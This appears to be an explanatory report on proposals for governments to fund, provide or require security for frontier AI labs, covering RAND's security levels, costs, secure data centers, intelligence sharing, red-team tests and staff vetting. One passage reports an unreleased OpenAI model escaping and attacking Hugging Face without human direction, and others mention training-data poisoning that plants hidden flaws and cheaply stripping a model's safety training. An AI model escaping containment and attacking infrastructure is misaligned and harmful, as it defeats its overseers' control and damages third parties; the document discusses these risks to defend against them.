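# Proposals for governments to fund or share the cost of securing frontier AI labs

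## What securing a frontier AI lab involves and how a government could pay

Frontier AI developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal what these companies make, and stopping them may cost more than a company chooses to spend. Researchers, think tanks and some people in the industry have therefore proposed that governments share the cost by providing money, buildings, services or contracts. Others think the companies should pay. Most of the proposals are American. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) states a premise that many of them share, which is that Washington must treat the security of the labs as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision."

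### What there is to protect

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. In a frontier model they fill terabytes of storage. The US research organization RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want the weights above all. Training takes chips, data and technical know-how on a scale that few organizations can match. Reported costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

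The developer also loses control over how a stolen model is used. A lab can monitor its customers, cut them off and train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with a stolen copy can use it unmonitored and undo that training. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) described how his research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, an openly released model, for a few hundred dollars.

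Besides model weights, attackers can target a lab's algorithmic insights, training data and staff. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights, which are the methods and design know-how that make models better. This knowledge is held in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Training data needs protection from tampering, because an attacker who adds poisoned material to it can plant a hidden flaw in the finished model. Staff are vulnerable to phishing, extortion and recruitment by foreign intelligence services.

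Spending protects some of these assets better than others. Model weights are large, and few people need to read them directly, so a lab can lock them away. A trick that fits in a few lines of code is much harder to contain, and a secure building does less to protect it.

### The RAND security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs.

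| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defense |
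| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on data output built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The step to SL5 is large. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data center operators, has drafted a standard for it. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the attacker it is meant to stop as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

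In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that proven technology is enough to build a secure inference data center, a facility that runs finished models under SL5 protection but does not train new ones. Because the facility has limited connections and fixed software, and few people may enter, RAND recommends it for national security and emergency work and for pilot projects, not for general use. Training at SL5 remains an open engineering problem. The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of choosing to.

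The upper levels are also less certain than the table suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A government that funds SL5 would therefore be paying for measures whose effectiveness experts dispute.

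### Where the leading labs stand

The newest evidence is a December 4, 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, around the middle of the scale, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, covers the same story but puts both companies below SL3.

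*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, gives a slightly more favorable assessment, rating the frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, with some measures from SL4. Anthropic, for instance, lets only approved programs run and limits how fast data can leave its network, though it enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

Labs seem to be moving up the scale slowly. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centers and model weights, that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. All of these are judgments by people with different access, so the trend is only rough.

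In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company began its limited release. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts that the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employee accounts in July. A startup has far fewer resources than a state, although controlling two accounts still falls short of obtaining a copy of the model weights.

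### What protection costs

Hardware accounts for some of the expense. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and block access from the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the CPU beside them for part of this, and commercial designs do not account for an attacker with physical access to the chip. Such features take years to develop, so a lab has to press chipmakers for them long before it places an order.

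Securing a lab's software requires people to audit the code, rewrite the weak parts and prevent most of it from accessing the model weights. A leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published a plan in 2025 for a national "sprint" to SL5.

Labs also need to vet and monitor their staff. The draft SL5 standard has five tiers of staff vetting. At the top tier, investigators interview the candidate and the candidate's references, the company monitors the person's work closely, and nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. Labs also compete for experienced counterintelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. But labs cannot buy everything they need for staff security. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private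 vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts, government information about candidates or new legal powers.

The draft's building requirements borrow from the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Those rules call for shielding against stray radio signals, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and intrusion alarms. IFP expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

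Slower research is the hardest cost to price. The draft standard requires the systems that hold the weights to be in a single facility, and any large transfer to another facility to be made on encrypted disks. This could rule out training runs spread over several sites. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the strict division of information usual in US government programs would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity at the labs, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote site.

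In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment with its developers' intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he may extend it if progress by January disappoints him. It is unclear how much Anthropic will lose by waiting, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it would simply use the time and chips for later stages of training.

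There are few good estimates of the total cost. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a lab's whole budget, but said he had no well-calibrated figure.

### Six ways for a government to carry part of the cost

A government can pay for security, provide it or require it. It pays when the company buys the protection and the state covers part of the bill, which is called cost-sharing if the state's share is stated in advance. It provides security when it uses its own staff or buildings to protect the lab. When it requires security, the law sets a standard and the company bears the cost, unless the law also provides funding. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and Anthropic's 2026 policy framework, as The Decoder describes it, includes security requirements for model weights. A legislature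 could combine such a rule with any of the six forms of support below, which differ in who owns the result and who pays for cost overruns.

A government can fund research into security technology that does not exist yet. IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation to fund AI hardware that resists physical attack. In the United States, the company or university that does the work usually keeps the patent, and the government receives a license. The agency normally commits a set sum. If a project goes over budget, either the agency adds money or the researchers cover the gap, cut the work back or stop.

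Grants and tax credits reduce the price of protection that a company buys for itself. Suppose a company budgets $100 million for a shielded building that it will own, and a tax credit refunds 30 percent of the cost. If the final bill is $150 million, the company's share rises from $70 million to $105 million and the treasury's from $30 million to $45 million, unless the law caps the credit. With a fixed grant of $30 million, the company would pay the whole overrun. Thiergart has suggested incentives that need not involve direct payments, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for labs that reach a given security level.

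A government can provide in-kind services instead of money. IFP proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, as a foreign intelligence service would, to find vulnerabilities before real attackers do. The agencies keep their tools and methods and cover the extra cost if an exercise runs long. The company keeps its systems but has to pay to fix the vulnerabilities, which can cost much more than the test.

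The government can also build the facility, alone or with industry. Under IFP's plan, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead construction. The government would own the sites, and public-private partnerships modeled on the Energy Department's national laboratories would run them. Owners normally pay for cost overruns, so taxpayers would pay for them here unless the partners agree beforehand on how to split them.

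A government can also pay for security through the price of what it buys. An agency might buy access to a model on the condition that it runs in a secure inference data center, and pay more than an ordinary customer would. The company owns the facility and may be able to serve other clients from it. If costs exceed the estimate, the company pays the excess under a fixed-price contract, while the government pays most of it under a contract that reimburses costs.

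Under insurance or liability relief, the state covers part of the damage after a failure, or limits what the company owes, and can demand good security in return. The company owns the protection it installs and pays for any cost overruns. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example, caps US nuclear operators' liability for an accident. When liability is capped, taxpayers or victims bear the losses above the cap.

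### Four positions on who should pay

Some proponents want the government to fund research and build secure facilities because they believe some of the necessary technology and buildings won't be developed otherwise. IFP's plan is the most complete example, though it also includes in-kind services.

A more modest proposal is for the government to provide services instead of money. It would supply threat intelligence, carry out test attacks and help with vetting, which companies cannot buy elsewhere at the same quality. Companies would still pay for ordinary security.

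Other proposals would have the government pay as a customer. Defense and intelligence agencies would require the protection they need in their contracts and pay for it through the contract price, which would tie public funding to government use.

The rival view is that companies should pay, because security is a cost of building a dangerous and valuable product. On this view, the government should set and enforce the standard. Someone can support a legal standard without holding this view. OpenAI, for example, asks governments both to set requirements and to "catalyze investment in cybersecurity."

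## The case for government-funded research and government-built secure data centers

The case for public money is strongest where a company cannot simply buy the protection it needs. According to IFP, no commercial AI data center was close to SL5 in August 2026. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, IFP's 2025 plan by Sella Nevo, proposes using public funds to reach SL5. Nevo also helped write the RAND study that defined the security levels.

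### The sprint to SL5

Nevo proposes a national program lasting two to three years. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work. It falls into five areas and involves many agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Nevo considers each action worth taking on its own, so an agency could start without waiting for the White House.

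| Area | What the government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Develop ways to audit the labs' code, rewrite weak parts and prove that programs meet their specifications | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share anti-tamper technology, fund more secure chips and clusters, trace the supply chain | DARPA, National Science Foundation, Commerce Department |
| Staff | Develop screening for people with sensitive access, advise on access controls | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, CAISI |
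| Facilities | Study, test and build an SL5 data center | CAISI, Departments of Defense and Energy |
| Security operations | Carry out test attacks, collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

Nevo proposes extending DARPA's TRACTOR program, which develops tools that translate code from C, a language prone to memory errors, into Rust, which prevents most of them. The new work would harden the core software of AI systems without changing what that software does. Nevo also proposes that DARPA start a program on formal verification for frontier AI, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. This normally takes rare expertise, so Nevo asks for methods that companies without specialists could use.

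The government already has tamper-resistant hardware technology that the companies lack, some of which it has not shared because it is sensitive. Nevo wants agencies to license or release more of it, and wants small-business research grants to help chipmakers build it into ordinary products. New research would aim for at least level 5 on the nine-step scale that US agencies use for technological maturity. At that level, components work in a realistic test setting but are not yet available to buy.

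The Commerce Department would track AI components from the factory to the data center, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. The government might then approve trusted suppliers, invest in domestic production or stockpile critical parts, much as it stockpiles oil. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from another think tank, IAPS, recommends similar tracking and trade rules to discourage companies from buying these components from China.

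Screening staff may require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Nevo also suggests that people who could single-handedly undermine a strategically important system may one day need special protection.

### Developing the tools before deciding to use them

Nevo wants the country to develop the tools and learn how to build the facilities, then decide whether to deploy them. Nevo calls this goal optionality and does not ask the labs to move to SL5 now. If a model turned out to matter for national security, its developer could install the tools, or a government agency could receive the model and protect it. The government could require the move, reward it or leave it to the company.

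Nevo writes that if national security came to depend on protecting frontier AI systems tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from being able to protect them. Research started today would shorten that wait without slowing the labs down, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can support the same program. That gives it a political advantage over a mandate.

But an option is useful only if there is time to exercise it. The SL5 Task Force's target of switching within six months works only if someone sees the need six months ahead. Software changes can wait until then, but buildings are harder to change, and IAPS argues that security costs less when a developer includes it from the start. If a lab keeps building ordinary data centers while the research proceeds, the option will become more expensive to use. Moving to a secure site late also does not recover copies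 that a spy has already taken. Keeping the option open works best against a danger that grows gradually and visibly, and Nevo does not say who would decide when to switch.

### From feasibility study to full-scale facility

Nevo proposes building the data centers in stages. CAISI and the Departments of Defense and Energy would begin with a feasibility study. It would cover construction requirements, the legal powers the project needs, how to operate the site, and whether existing government or commercial sites are suitable for conversion.

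The Defense or Energy Department would then fund or run small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not pretrain new ones. Engineers would use the facilities to test individual parts of SL5 and solve design problems, and staff would train there. The facilities would also handle sensitive work for government clients, and they could take in a model whose importance became clear only after it was trained.

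If the pilots succeeded, full-scale construction would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo thinks this stage is unlikely to happen without government support. The government-owned sites would be modeled on national laboratories. At most of those laboratories, a contractor, such as a university or a company, employs the staff and manages the daily work. Only vetted people needed to run the new sites could enter them.

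In an August 2026 report on preparing for AI that automates AI research, IFP proposed something closer to the middle stage. It recommended that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centers agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and build a prototype cluster at SL4 or SL5. The cluster would be used for sensitive government work, and companies could move highly sensitive weights there in an emergency. AI companies, chipmakers or cloud companies might contribute the hardware, so some of the support would go from industry to government.

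The 2026 report gives two more reasons for building the cluster. A model that can do AI research on its own would be unusually valuable to steal, because the thief could use it to develop further models. IFP also argues that testing future models inside a secure cluster would reduce the risk of a model escaping. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently escaped and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides AI infrastructure, without a person directing it.

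IFP also wants a separate data center where outsiders could check what kind of computation is running, as a basis for international agreements. It advises against combining it with the secure data center, because some verification devices would give attackers and disloyal staff more ways in. A government that wanted both would have to pay for two facilities.

### What RAND's inference facility would protect

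RAND published the most developed design for a pilot of this kind in August 2026. The design divides a secure inference data center into strictly separated partitions, so an intruder who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes, hardware links that carry signals in only one direction, connect parts of the system. In a simple diode, one end can only send and the other can only receive, so no software error can reverse the flow.

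An inference service still has to take in prompts and send out answers, so data must cross between partitions safely. RAND calls for formal verification of the protocols that govern these crossings. It would follow the same approach from the overall concept down to the circuits, and include only the features the facility needs, so that attackers have fewer features to exploit.

In a passage that IFP quotes, RAND's researchers say they have "high confidence" that such a facility could protect the weights, algorithms and inference data for five years of operation. They are judging a design, and they recommend detailed engineering and a prototype as the next steps. Government hackers could then attack the prototype.

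The facility's simplicity makes it defensible but unsuitable for training, because researchers who train a model constantly change their code and move large amounts of data. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues try to solve this harder problem with an isolated network that would support development and training as well. Encrypted links could connect it to other sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Closed zones within the network, called weight enclaves, would contain every system with direct access to the weights. Code could run in an enclave only after it had been tested and digitally signed, and researchers would do the rest of their work outside it.

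A government-funded inference facility could protect selected models, but the lab that made them would remain exposed. By the time a model arrives at the facility, it has already spent months on the lab's own network, where a spy may have copied it. The lab may also want to keep a copy for further training. The facility would also do little to protect algorithmic insights. RAND thinks that defending those against highly capable states could require isolated workplaces, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

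### What the facilities would cost

IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof-of-concept inference facility and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. It does not say whether these sums include the AI chips, the land or five years of operating costs. IFP suggests that companies donate the hardware, which would reduce the public share if the estimates include chips. If they don't, the facility would cost more than estimated. IFP notes elsewhere that one rack-scale AI system, a cabinet of linked chips and supporting equipment, can cost over $3 million. At that price, $50 million would buy about 16 of them and leave almost nothing for the building.

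These are modest sums for the organizations involved. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than the whole proof of concept would cost. Even the highest estimate, $345 million, is less than twice the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A leading lab could afford that, so expense alone does not explain why the market lacks such facilities. A likelier reason is that few ordinary customers would accept a service with fixed software and very limited connections. Defense and intelligence agencies might, and it is reasonable to expect them to pay for a facility they would use. This argument is narrower than the claim that taxpayers should help secure the labs in general.

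The full-scale plan would cost far more, since even $20 billion, a low reading of Nevo's "tens of billions," is almost 60 times RAND's highest estimate. Nevo does not separate the cost of the security from the cost of the data center itself, which would be expensive even with ordinary protection. If most of the money went on chips, power and cooling, the government would be financing the kind of computing capacity that companies already buy. Some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The case for public funding is stronger for the extra cost of SL5, which covers shielding, special hardware, guards and vetting. A partnership could charge the labs for the computing capacity and leave only that extra cost to the taxpayer. Congress would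 need a breakdown of the two costs before deciding on a sum.

### Research on secure training

If RAND is right that proven technology is enough for secure inference, public research money would do more good if spent on securing training. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes ways to spend it, including a research consortium of government, AI companies and universities led jointly by DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

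Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get help from publicly funded researchers and early access to the results. They would keep full commercial rights to what the consortium developed, and the government could use it without limit for its own purposes. These terms are generous to the companies because, Kraprayoon argues, researchers cannot work on frontier systems without their cooperation.

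For technology with clear milestones, such as secure clusters for large training runs, Kraprayoon suggests advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product that meets a stated specification and developers compete to make it. The public pays only for something that works, so the developers carry most of the risk of failure. However, the government would need a precise specification. The draft SL5 standard might supply one, although it is still changing and leaves some questions about training open.

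Kraprayoon gives a more specific explanation than the usual ones, externalities and competition, for why companies have not done this work. Protection against state attackers probably takes several years of research, and companies can fail to coordinate when nobody has shown clear demand for the result. A chipmaker will not redesign a product for a handful of labs that might want the new features. If uncertain demand is the obstacle, a firm promise to buy may achieve more than a research grant of the same size.

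The sums in the memo are small. A fellowship program for young researchers, including its grant budget, would cost about $40 million a year. Agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to this work, though Kraprayoon expects the full program to need dedicated money from Congress. Only part of the program would protect model weights, because the memo also covers research on unexpected model behavior and on interactions among AI agents.

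### Partnerships with companies and allies

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), a paper for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, Zelikow, Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Jason Matheny (who led RAND at the time) give a different reason for public funding. They worry about what hostile governments could do with the most advanced AI. To find out, evaluators would have to elicit or even build dangerous capabilities, just as vaccine researchers sometimes work with live pathogens in costly high-containment laboratories. That work would itself need strong protection, probably at SL5, which RAND had judged out of reach without government help.

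Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect that public institutions will match the companies' capital, staff and know-how, so private firms would do most of the work in partnership with the state. The government would provide some money directly by buying services under contracts that outlast the annual budget cycle, because a company cannot justify a large investment based on one year's appropriation. If the government relies on companies that depend on private capital, it also has an indirect stake in their profits and their ability to raise more. Where it provides capital itself, it gains a further say in how they handle the risks of the technology, which some people see as a danger.

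Nevo would have the government own the most secure data centers, whereas the partnership proposed by Zelikow and colleagues would leave most of the frontier capability in private hands. They advise against relying heavily on nationalization or "blunt coercion," although they note that the Defense Production Act lets the president claim chips and other resources for defense. They also suggest faster building permits for a few urgent defense projects, which would lower the cost of a secure site without a subsidy. They do not estimate the total cost.

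It also addresses physical attack, a risk that better encryption cannot reduce. Data centers are easy to find and to attack, and the authors expect companies to look to governments for warnings about threats and for active defense. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, according to Brookings. A company can pay for stronger walls and spare capacity, but it can hardly run its own air defenses, so that cost is the hardest to leave to the private sector. The threat of drone strikes is a reason for the state to defend important sites, but it has little bearing on who should pay for SL5, because a drone strike does not steal model weights.

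Zelikow and colleagues also plan to involve allies from the start. They would expand the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, choosing new members by what they can contribute instead of automatically including the whole Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Members could pool expertise, energy and capital, and some of the data centers could be outside the United States, though only a few governments may be able to secure them. They do not say how the members would divide the cost. They warn that American security habits and export rules tend to obstruct multinational work. A US-owned facility that admitted only people with American clearances would have that problem, because the leading labs employ researchers from many countries.

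*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) places more emphasis on state supervision. Arnold, a political scientist, would sort models into tiers by factors such as their ability to make autonomous decisions and plan strategically. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of middle-tier models would have to evaluate their safety and disclose more about them, while the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For the highest tier, Arnold wants government-audited data centers, staff with federal clearances, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

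Arnold's premise is that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state, and that secure data centers take years to build while models improve in months. Federal partnerships would strengthen the leading labs financially, making the security spending a "strategic co-investment" and not just a regulatory burden. Arnold gives no figure for the spending and does not say what share each side would pay. The money seems partly meant to make strict duties acceptable to the industry. That may be sensible politics, but it does not show that the labs could not pay to meet those duties themselves.

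### What the US government has started

Work on standards is further along than construction. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares the threats to AI data centers with their existing protection and draws on experience with supercomputers. An alert by the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), links the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The draft's recommendations are basic, so it is an early step toward the SL4 and SL5 guidelines that IFP wants.

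The secure facility was still a recommendation in August 2026, when both IFP and RAND urged others to start work on a prototype. RAND had paid for its design study with its own income and philanthropic gifts. Zelikow and colleagues reported that the Energy Department already had plans in 2024 to expand secure computing at its Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore laboratories, but they doubted that the United States was planning to invest as much as threat evaluation would require. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a security playbook for highly sensitive AI systems. Arnold endorsed the bill, calling it a "down payment" on the security framework that the country needs.

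## The case for government services instead of money

Governments can also help a lab without paying any of its bills. Intelligence agencies collect secrets about foreign hackers, employ skilled hackers and hold records that a private investigator cannot search. Supporters of in-kind services want the agencies to use these resources to help the labs. In a submission to the federal government, IAPS (2025) urged it to use its "unique capabilities and authorities" to protect AI supply chains from theft and tampering. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after the success of China's DeepSeek model, cites estimates that Chinese AI was only 7 to 10 months behind. With a lead that short, the United States could lose most of it through the theft of a single unreleased model.

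*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, gives the fullest account of what agencies could offer. It draws on 17 interviews held between January and March 2025 with people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity field. The researchers asked which measures on RAND's security scale the labs found hardest, and where the government could add something unique, such as intelligence or technical expertise.

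That question favors services, because governments are not the only source of money. The interviewers mentioned financial help as a possibility, but the study recommends it only in a few places, such as for large-scale tests of confidential computing, which isolates data from the rest of the computer while a chip processes it. The team spoke to few current lab employees, so the study is a better guide to what agencies could supply than to what labs would accept. Some officials were also reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking office.

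### Intelligence on attackers

A lab can see what reaches its own network, but an intelligence agency may also know who sent it, what they want and which other companies they are attacking. Mitch and colleagues divide this knowledge into three levels. Strategic intelligence covers whether and how hard a foreign state is targeting frontier models. Operational intelligence describes the methods of a particular campaign, and tactical intelligence consists of details a security team can act on at once, such as a malicious internet address.

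One industry expert said that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. Executives can hardly judge whether SL4 is worth its price if they don't know whether a state is trying to break in, so a good briefing might lead a company to spend more of its own money.

Mitch and colleagues sketch how an exchange could work. In their example, intelligence agencies discover a phishing campaign against AI labs. They write a "tearline," a version of the secret report that leaves out anything that would reveal its sources, and one lead agency passes it to the labs. The labs search their networks for signs of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names, returns the results to the intelligence agencies, and sends more detail to the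 labs that found something.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing intelligence with labs. A tearline, the version of an intelligence report cleared for wider release, may leave out the details that would have made it useful. Only employees with security clearances can read the full report, and they need access to a secure room. Google already handles classified data, but newer labs may lack the facilities. Even a cleared employee cannot share the report with an uncleared colleague who has to fix the problem it describes.

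There is also a legal obstacle, because companies want protection from liability when they share information about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered such protection but was due to expire in September 2025. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to update it and clarify that it covers AI labs and weaknesses specific to AI.

Money cannot replace government intelligence. Security firms sell threat reports, but no firm can lawfully sell a lab the messages that the NSA intercepts or the reports of a CIA agent abroad. A lab also cannot pay intelligence agencies to look for threats to it. The federal National Intelligence Priorities Framework guides what the agencies collect, and the RAND team suggests reviewing how highly it ranks threats to AI labs.

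It is less certain that labs would use the information. Interviewees said that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies to deal with was confusing. The RAND team proposes a single point of contact and thinks that CISA or the NSA might be better suited to intelligence work than CAISI. It cites a 2019 survey in which at most 18 percent of security practitioners named a government program as their main source of threat information. It also warns that security staff can receive more information than they can process and miss important warnings.

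### Test attacks with classified knowledge

Red teams carry out test attacks, like the quarterly ones in Nevo's plan. Some government red teams read classified reports on foreign hackers, so they can copy the methods of a particular intelligence service. They also know the kind of isolated network that holds government secrets, and an SL5 lab would need networks like that.

Government red teams can also spend longer on a test. A CISA red team spent eight months on a single federal agency, testing its defenses for nearly 200 days. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, according to the RAND team's survey of providers' websites. The government's classified knowledge is a stronger reason to involve it, because a lab could pay a commercial team to stay for eight months but could not buy that knowledge.

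A government tester can also help companies it did not test by publishing the common mistakes it finds, while a commercial tester normally reports only to its client. In October 2023 the NSA and CISA published a list of ten common security mistakes, based on many of their assessments. They could publish a similar list for AI labs, with the labs' consent.

The labs may refuse because they fear for their trade secrets and customers' data, or worry that a test will interrupt their work. Giving the government a list of their weaknesses could also invite more scrutiny. The NSA has its own interests in the labs' products. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency plays a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models.

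Mitch and colleagues suggest that the two sides first agree on the limits of a test and who may see the results. They could then start with a "purple team" exercise, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. The defenders learn from this, but it cannot show whether they would have noticed a real intruder. CISA and the NSA already test some defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure for free, and the RAND team proposes offering the same tests to frontier labs.

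### Background checks with government records

A company can call a candidate's references and check for criminal convictions, but it cannot search government files for links to a foreign intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could do this for the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for security clearances, would handle the first two.

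| Service | What the government does | What the lab receives | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Investigates the person, then keeps watching criminal, financial and terrorism databases | An employee with a clearance | Open only to US citizens |
| Tailored investigation | Runs selected checks, such as for foreign intelligence ties | Findings, which the lab uses to decide on hiring or access | Needs new legal authority and procedures |
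| Name screening | Compares names from the lab with security databases | A pass or a fail | Old or incomplete records can produce false matches |

The tailored investigation suits the labs best because it could include researchers who are not US citizens, but the agency cannot offer it yet. Full clearances use an existing process, though the government would have to extend it to people who do no work under a federal contract. A lab that required clearances for its most sensitive jobs could lose some of its best researchers.

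Name screening has precedents in other industries. Port workers go through identity, criminal and terrorism checks, and chemical plants once had to check their staff against the federal terrorist watchlist. The chemical program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to a plant. The vetting ended in 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority expire.

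A background check that returns only a pass or fail gives a lab little information, and a researcher who fails because of an outdated record may never learn why. Employers must also obey state laws, such as California's ban on asking about criminal history on a first job application. None of these checks would catch a spy who has no record. Many checks also focus on espionage and terrorism, so they can miss an employee who is careless or who might sell secrets for money.

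### Counterintelligence advice and security guidance

Advice is the simplest service to provide. Government analysts could help a lab estimate which attacks it is most likely to face, such as a break-in over the internet, an approach to an employee or a tampered chip. Labs can hire people with this experience, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former officers bring skill and contacts, but they no longer have access to the agency's current files.

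Some advice can help every lab at once. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. Several measures had no detailed standard, including limits on how fast data can leave a system and ways to monitor every contact with the model weights. They want NIST to fill these gaps with help from industry, although they worry that NIST's careful process may be too slow for AI companies.

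Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies also work on such standards through the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. An intelligence agency's special contribution is its knowledge of which measures real attackers have defeated, but it may not be able to publish that.

### What Congress and the NSA have committed to

Guidance is also the service with the clearest basis in US law. Section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the NSA's AI Security Center to develop guidance to protect AI technology from theft by hostile states. This task is much like the one in the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act.

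AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text of a section that requires the NSA's director to publish security guidance. The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI technology, the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help a hostile state most, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The director may choose whether to classify the guidance. The section also lets the NSA work with companies that agree to take part and provide them with computing resources. It sets no deadline, specifies no sum of money and does not require companies to follow the guidance. It also does not mention test attacks on company networks or background checks on their staff.

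Congress did authorize money for other parts of the same act, including $150 million a year for two years to control American investment in sensitive foreign technology (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The AI Security Center may still have money for the work, but the NSA's detailed budget is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government is spending on protecting the labs.

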